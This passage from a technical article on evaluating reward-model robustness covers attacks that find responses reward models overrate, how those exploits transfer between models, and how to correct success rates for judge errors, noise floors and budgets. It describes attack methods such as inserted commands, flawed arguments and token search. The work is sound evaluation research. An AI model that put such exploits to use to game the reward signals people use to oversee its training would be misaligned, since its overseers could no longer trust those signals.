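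A new test of Bukharin and colleagues' final reward model should therefore use attackers that work differently from Adv-RM. Testers could train a policy on the reward model's scores through a scrambled vocabulary, as Zhang and colleagues did, or keep Adv-RM but replace its second reward model with one from another family. If either attack succeeded, it would show that the retraining had fixed only the weaknesses Adv-RM could find.

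### Borrowed exploits on decision models

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how attacks transfer on a larger scale, but between decision models rather than reward models. A decision model reads content and, like a reward model, returns a judgment instead of text. The judgment can be a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale. Unlike most exploits of reward models, the attacks in these benchmarks edit an input whose correct answer the tester already knows.

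*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe. A language model proposed 24 edits at a time, was shown how far each had moved Jev's decision, and then proposed more. The attacks turned 46.3 percent of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones, compared with a noise floor of 0.17 percent. The researchers then tested the same edited inputs on eight other models without further search.

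| Attack | Jev, tuned (%) | Eight other models, borrowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed characters | 24.1 | 6.7–12.7 |
| Command to give a certain answer | 92.0 | 52.8–89.7 |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2 | 55.0–96.0 |
| Extra options that are almost right | 8.3 | 17.3–83.9 |
| All 12 methods | 46.3 | 34.0–51.7 |

Borrowed attacks did much better here than in the Adv-RM experiment, and two of the eight models had higher overall rates than Jev. These results are consistent with the inequality, which compares attacks on the same model. An attack tuned to each of the other models might well have succeeded more often than the borrowed one, which is why Hu and colleagues call their transfer rates lower bounds.

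The gain from tuning is clearest on Jev itself, where the researchers compared different amounts of search on the same 465 question-method pairs. A single proposed edit succeeded in 13.1 percent of cases, and the full search succeeded in 43.2 percent. Attacks that finished within 24 queries succeeded in 29.0 percent of cases, so about half of the gain came early. Having 24 edits to choose from seems to have mattered about as much as learning from Jev's responses over further rounds. The researchers sent each final edit three more times and required at least two wrong decisions, so picking a lucky result from many tries can't explain the increase.

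Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecisionRobust* that many apparent successes were not real. They built 10,093 edited inputs with Jev as the target and tried them on five other models. An edit can change a question's meaning and its correct answer, and a model that gives the new answer has made no mistake. To exclude such cases, they had two other language models answer each edited question without seeing the original answer, and counted an edit only if both still gave that answer. This check lowered the share of questions with at least one successful edit from 69.7 to 36.6 percent on Jev, and from 38.9–51.9 percent to 12.5–22.5 percent on the other five models.

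Excluding these edits also made tuning look more valuable. Jev's rate was 1.5 times the average of the other five before the check and 2.1 times afterwards. An edit that changes the correct answer will "fool" every competent model, so it looks like an exploit that transfers perfectly. But the check also discards valid edits that mislead either of the two checking models, and edits that mislead many models are the most likely to be removed. The true advantage of tuning probably lies between the two figures.

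Hu and colleagues had the same problem with options that are almost right. Without checking whether the original answer was still correct, they would have reported a success rate of 38.4 percent on Jev instead of 8.3 percent. The equivalent for reward models is an edited response that has become good. A careless tester would record it as a weakness shared by every sound reward model.

### What makes an exploit transfer

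An exploit works on a second reward model if both models reward the same bad feature. They may have learned this bias from the same preference data, for example if annotators tended to prefer longer answers, or inherited it from the same base model. They may also have developed it separately, as when both reward confident reasoning because it usually accompanies a correct answer.

The results for Omni-Judge suggest that the base model matters. Before any retraining, strings from other Llama models worked on 99 percent of questions, while strings from other families worked on 30.4 percent, even though there were more than twice as many of them. Removing strings with special characters, chat markup, references to the answer or verdict words lowered the second rate to 1.4 percent, so most of the exploits that transferred to Omni-Judge depended on format. On Qwen3-30B, the same filter lowered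 the rate only from 98.3 to 94.5 percent, because ordinary phrases also worked on it.

The decision models give some support to the idea of a common bias. Flawed arguments worked on all eight of the other models, which are built differently. The attack with almost-right options worked best on two models that choose the option most similar to the input, which Hu and colleagues think fits the models' design. Character changes transferred poorly. The search needed a median of 578 queries to find a successful change on Jev, so the spellings it found probably exploit some detail of that one model. *DecisionRobust* reports a similar result for images, where pixel changes optimized on three models at once transferred only weakly to many others.

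An exploit of one reward model may not work on another, even if both were trained on the same data from the same base model, at least when an attacker looks for exploits that don't transfer. In the synthetic experiment of Bukharin and colleagues, the target and the second reward model differed only in their random seed. Adv-RM successfully attacked the target on every test prompt by searching for responses that the second model scored low.

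### Measuring transfer with a source-by-target table

A tester can measure transfer by tuning an attack to each of several reward models, then scoring every attack's responses with every model. The table below gives invented success rates, in percent, for three reward models, two of which (A and B) share a base model.

| Attack tuned to | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
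| A | 80 | 50 | 5 |
| B | 45 | 70 | 35 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Null attack | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each column describes one target. For A, the tuned attack succeeds on 80 percent of prompts and the best borrowed one on 45 percent, so a tester who used only borrowed exploits would have missed at least 35 percentage points. For C, the exploits borrowed from B succeed on 35 percent of prompts and the tuned attack on only 20 percent, so the tuned attack must have been weak, and the best lower bound for C is 35 percent. A tester who had only A's exploits and no attack tuned to C would have reported 5 percent for C, barely above the noise floor.

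Filling in the table for ten reward models takes only ten attacks. Each response needs one gold score, because its quality doesn't depend on which reward model scores it. The other 90 entries need only new proxy scores, each standardized with the target's own scores for ordinary responses. But because the gold scores are reused, a judge's mistake about one response affects a whole row. If the judge wrongly marks a good response as bad, that response will look like an exploit of every reward model that scores it highly.

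The off-diagonal entries can change a great deal depending on whether the denominator includes attack responses that failed on their own target. If A's attack succeeds on 80 of 100 prompts and 50 of those exploits also work on B, the transfer rate is 50 percent of all prompts but 62.5 percent of A's exploits. The entries can also change a great deal if the target was used to build the attack. In a table for Adv-RM, the entries for the other two attacks on the 70B Nemotron model would need a note, because the attackers were rewarded in part for its low scores.

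A table of existing reward models shows how much exploits transfer but usually not why, because models from the same family tend to share both a base model and training data. A tester could separate the two with a small experiment, training reward models from two base models on two preference datasets and repeating each of the four combinations with a second random seed. Transfer between models that differ only in seed is the baseline. If transfer falls sharply from that baseline when only the dataset changes, the exploits come mainly from the preference data, and if it falls when only the base model changes, they come mainly from the base model. If it stays high even when both change, the likely cause is a bias common to all four combinations, which a fixed suite could reasonably test for.

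## How can success rates be compared across reward models?

A common objection to adaptive attacks is that they give each reward model a different test. If one attack succeeds by repeating the prompt and another by leaving out punctuation, their success rates don't seem comparable. A fixed suite of responses seems fairer because every reward model scores the same ones.

A fair comparison requires the same attack procedure for each reward model, though the responses it produces can differ. Reusing the responses that exploited one model on another would mostly show whether the two share a weakness. The tester therefore keeps the prompts, counting rule, judge, budget and tuning effort the same. Each success rate then estimates how often that amount of effort produces an exploit.

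Tamber and colleagues made this kind of comparison between seven versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model that differed only in their training. They ran the same searches against every version, with a limit of 512 steps, starting from the same 300 rejected responses to 100 prompts, though the searches could find different edits for each version. Simple edits to characters and words succeeded on 93.3 percent of responses against the version with ordinary training and 62.7 percent against the version trained with a combination of four kinds of adversarial training. Training is the natural explanation for the gap, since everything else was the same.

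These rates are comparable with each other but not with rates from other papers. The researchers dropped every prompt on which any of their models already ranked a rejected response first. This stops existing errors from counting as successful attacks, but it leaves only prompts that were easy for all the models. Adding another reward model could change the set of prompts.

### What remains of the objection

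Tuning effort is hard to equalize across reward models. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers developed existing attacks and their default settings on existing defenses, so the same settings may work badly on a new one. Adv-RM, for example, depends heavily on the weight given to its second reward model. If the best weight differs between the two reward models being compared, using the same weight for both could create a large gap in success rates even if the two are equally exploitable.

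A tester should therefore run the same search for good settings on each model rather than use identical settings for all of them. For example, the tester could try ten settings on each model, choose each model's best setting using prompts that aren't in the test, and then run the test once. Human insight is harder to equalize, since a researcher may have attacked one reward model for months and another for a week.

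*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for attacks on language models, records the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of sampling responses. Both should match across reward models. If only the totals match, one model may have faced a carefully optimized attack and the other just a large number of samples.

A procedure can also suit one reward model better than another. The table shows success rates in percent for four of the versions Tamber and colleagues tested.

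| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Against simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Against gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 |
| Four methods combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

The version trained against simple edits looks more robust than the version trained against gradient-guided swaps when the attack uses simple edits, but much less robust when the attack uses gradient-guided swaps.

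Sometimes the attack procedure has to differ between reward models. Bukharin and colleagues used the 70B Nemotron as Adv-RM's second reward model when they attacked the Skywork and 340B Nemotron models. The 70B model couldn't serve as its own second model, so they used an in-house model when attacking it. Adv-RM's success rates on the three targets may differ partly because one second model guided the attacker better than the other. Using the in-house model against all three targets would have removed this source of difference.

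Testers can reduce these problems, but not completely remove them, by running several kinds of attack on every reward model. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because no attack is the strongest against every model.

### A comparison from start to finish

Suppose reward model A fails on 4 percent of the responses in a fixed test suite and reward model B fails on 12 percent. A then looks three times as robust as B.

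The tester then trains an attacker against each model, with the same number of GPU-hours and the same number of trial settings. For each of 200 new prompts, the attacker writes eight responses and submits the one with the highest proxy score. The null attack does the same with eight ordinary responses. A submitted response counts as an exploit if its proxy score is above the average for ordinary responses and the judge marks it as bad. The best of eight almost always scores above that average, so whether it counts usually depends on the judge's mark.

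The attack succeeds on 62 percent of prompts against A and 35 percent against B. The null attack gives noise floors of 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B. Human labels show that the judge has a true-positive rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent on all of these responses.

The tester first corrects all four rates for the judge's errors. This gives (62 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 67.1 percent, for the attack on A and (10 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 5.9 percent, for A's floor. Removing the floor then gives (67.1 − 5.9)/(100 − 5.9), or 65 percent. The table shows the same steps for both models, in percent.

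| Reward model | Fixed suite | Attack, observed | Attack, judge corrected | Floor, observed | Floor, judge corrected | Attack, floor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 62 | 67.1 | 10 | 5.9 | 65.0 |
| B | 12 | 35 | 35.3 | 20 | 17.6 | 21.4 |

The ranking has reversed. The suite's result is still correct for the responses it contains, but A has weaknesses that those responses don't test. Perhaps A's developer trained it against similar exploits.

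When the judge makes the same errors on attack responses and ordinary ones, the two corrections combine into one formula, with *r* for the observed rate and *F* for the observed floor:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{r-F}{\text{TPR}-F}$$

This gives 52/80 for A and 15/70 for B. The false-positive rate cancels out because false alarms raise both the attack's rate and the floor. If the four observed rates are independent and the judge's error rates are known exactly, the 95 percent intervals run from about 56 to 74 percent for A and from 10 to 33 percent for B, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the reversal.

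Which reward model is better still depends on its use. A is better for a developer who only picks the best of eight ordinary responses, because it selects a bad one on 5.9 percent of prompts, compared with 17.6 percent for B. B is better for someone who expects strong optimization against the reward model. In that case, the rates before removing the floor (67.1 percent for A and 35.3 percent for B) are also relevant, because a bad response does the same harm whether the attack or chance produced it.

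The result depends on the assumption that the judge errs equally often on both attackers' responses. In the next table, only the judge's error rates on responses from the attack on A change.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | A's rate, judge corrected | A's rate, floor removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 65% |
| 70% | 5% | 88% | 87% |
| 90% | 30% | 53% | 50% |
| 90% | 52% | 26% | 22% |

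If the judge misses more of A's exploits, the true gap between A and B is even larger. If the true-positive rate were below 62 percent, A's corrected rate would exceed 100 percent, which would suggest that the error rates don't fit the data. False alarms narrow the gap, but the judge would have to flag about 52 percent of the harmless responses before A's rate fell to B's.

An error rate that high is possible. Measured against human ratings, DeepSeek-R1's was at least 45 percent in one of Bukharin and colleagues' tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which an attack's success rates were 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the same attack's rates were 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet, which reverses the ranking.

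### Combining several attackers

With several attackers, there are three common ways to reach a single figure. Let *s_ia* be 1 if attacker *a* succeeds on prompt *i* and 0 otherwise, with *N* prompts and *m* attackers. The mean rate, the highest single rate and the share of prompts on which any attacker succeeds are always in this order:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}s_{ia}\;\le\;\max_a\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ia}\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max_a s_{ia}$$

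They can rank reward models quite differently. The table shows invented results, in percent, for four attackers against three more reward models.

| Reward model | Each attacker's rate | Mean | Highest | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40, 40, 40, 40, all on the same prompts | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 25, 25, 25, 25, all on different prompts | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| E | 80, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

C is the weakest by the mean, E by the highest rate, and D by the share of prompts that any attacker breaks.

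The mean success rate across attack methods describes an attacker who picks a method at random, and anyone can lower it by adding useless methods to the list. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, criticizes researchers who present a defense as strong because it resists most of the attacks in a table. In his example, three attacks cause error rates of 3, 11 and 99 percent, and the last is enough to show that the defense failed. Averages over a fixed suite can hide weaknesses in the same way. *HARVE* reports average scores for eight reward models, but each was mediocre or worse on at least one category of exploit.

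The choice between the average and the highest success rate also affects how much a defense seems to help. In the table from Tamber and colleagues, the combined training lowered the average rate across the three attacks from 96.0 to 74.8 percent, but lowered the highest rate for any single attack only from 99.3 to 97.0 percent.

The highest rate measures the success of an attacker who must choose one method for all prompts, but it can greatly understate the success of one who can choose a method for each prompt. Goodfellow gives an extreme case with *n* attacks and *n* inputs, where each attack works on a different input. The highest rate is 1/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, but an attacker who tries every attack on each input always succeeds. He therefore recommends counting an input as broken if any attack works on it, which he calls attack bundling.

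The budget for the bundled rate must be counted separately, because four attackers use four times as many tries as one. For a fair comparison, a single attacker would get as many tries as the four combined. Goodfellow describes repeated random starts of a single attack as a form of bundling. Two bundled rates are comparable only if both reward models faced the same attackers, each with the same budget.

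A success rate that counts a prompt when any attacker succeeds also needs its own noise floor. If four attackers each submit their best of eight responses, the null attack must also submit its best of eight four times. In the comparison of A and B, four independent null attacks would raise A's observed floor from 10 to 34 percent and B's from 20 to 59 percent. The real floors would probably be lower, because tries on the same prompt are not independent.

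Bundling assumes that the attacker can see which attack worked. Goodfellow notes that this may not hold if an image classifier's output is random or if the service bans users who try many attacks. An optimizer has access only to a reward model's proxy scores, so the tester can apply the same limit by submitting only the response with the highest proxy score from all the attackers. The resulting success rate may be lower than that of the best single attacker.

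### Fixed budget or fixed success rate

Carlini and colleagues describe two common definitions of robustness for image classifiers. One is the worst loss within a given limit on the change to the image, and the other is the smallest change that causes an error. For reward models, the equivalents are the success rate at a fixed budget and the budget needed to reach a fixed success rate:

$$B_q(R)=\min\{B:\alpha(R,B)\ge q\}$$

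Here α(*R*, *B*) is the success rate against reward model *R* with budget *B*, and *q* is the chosen rate, such as 50 percent.

The success rate at a fixed budget is easy to understand and to correct for judge errors and the noise floor, but it stops distinguishing reward models once nearly every attack succeeds. In the experiments of Tamber and colleagues, swaps proposed by a language model succeeded 96 to 99.3 percent of the time against all seven versions. The average number of steps still differed, at 48.6 for ordinary training and 83.1 for the combination of four methods.

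Lowering the attack's search budget would also have spread out the success rates, but it can make a defense look better than it is. Tamber and colleagues found this with a retriever, a model that finds relevant passages for a query. When they limited the attack to 128 steps and fewer candidates per step, adversarial training seemed to reduce the success rate much more than it did in the full search.

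Measuring the budget needed for a fixed rate raises a different problem, because some attacks never succeed. Tamber and colleagues write that they recorded these as 512 steps, but in a table caption they describe the average as covering only successful attacks. The discrepancy matters for the version with combined training, where simple edits took 276 steps on average. If that average includes failures, the successful attacks averaged only about 135 steps, and a limit above 512 would have raised the overall average. The median avoids this problem as long as more than half of the attacks succeed. Otherwise, the tester should report that the required budget is above the limit.

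In reinforcement learning, the corresponding measure is the number of training steps before quality declines. Bukharin and colleagues say this was the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness before their attack. They add that it requires costly human evaluation and that small declines are easy to miss.

The budget an attack needs to reach a given success rate should also be compared with that of a null attack, since ordinary sampling may reach the same rate with enough tries. An attack that breaks half the prompts in 20 tries is 20 times as efficient as ordinary sampling if sampling needs 400 tries to do the same, but adds little if sampling needs only 25. Where possible, a report should give the whole curve of success rate against budget, so that readers can find either the rate at a given budget or the budget needed for a given rate.

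### What a report must state

Other researchers can reuse a success rate if the report states:

- the exact reward model and prompts
- the counting rule, including whether the rate is a share of prompts or of responses
- the judge and its error rates on this attack's responses
- the budget, the tuning effort, and the number of tries with the rule for choosing among them
- the noise floor under the same conditions
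- the result of every try, with the responses saved as text

Saving the text matters because, as *AdversariaLLM* warns, some token sequences that work when fed directly to a model can't be produced by any text input.

The table applies this list to Adv-RM and to the token search in *Reward Under Attack*.

| Item | Adv-RM | *Reward Under Attack* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and prompts | names the targets, but one attack used an unnamed in-house second model | names the targets and uses eight solutions for the search and eight for the test |
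| Counting rule | two exact rules, but the unit is unclear for some rates | none, only average scores |
| Judge | names the judges, but gives no error rates | none needed, because the solutions were already flawed |
| Budget and tuning | gives GPU-hours for training, but not for tuning, and two different numbers of tries for Textfooler | gives the search settings and one random seed, but no GPU-hours |
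| Noise floor | none | scores without inserted tokens, but no success rate for random tokens |
| Result of every try | not in the paper | not in the paper |

The most serious omissions in Adv-RM concern the leading reward models, for which Bukharin and colleagues used only the pairwise rule. The results show that all three models are exploitable, but without noise floors or judge error rates for each target, the results are weak evidence about which model is most robust. The human ratings could help estimate the language-model judges' errors if the researchers published the verdicts for each pair.

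Tiwari and colleagues also leave out the settings for the reinforcement learning attack that fooled the Qwen model, so another researcher couldn't repeat the same attack on a new reward model and compare the results.

The averages for the token search give only rough limits on a success rate. Suppose a flawed solution counts as a success if it scores at least 0.5. With 100 inserted tokens, the smaller Skywork model's average on the eight test solutions was 0.924. At least seven must have succeeded, because two scores below 0.5 would have kept the average below 0.875 even if the other six were 1. But the average of 0.305 before the attack allows anywhere from zero to four successes, so the starting rate could have been as high as 50 percent. For the larger Skywork model, the average of 0.389 with 50 tokens allows anywhere from zero to six. Publishing the eight individual scores would have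 given the exact rates.
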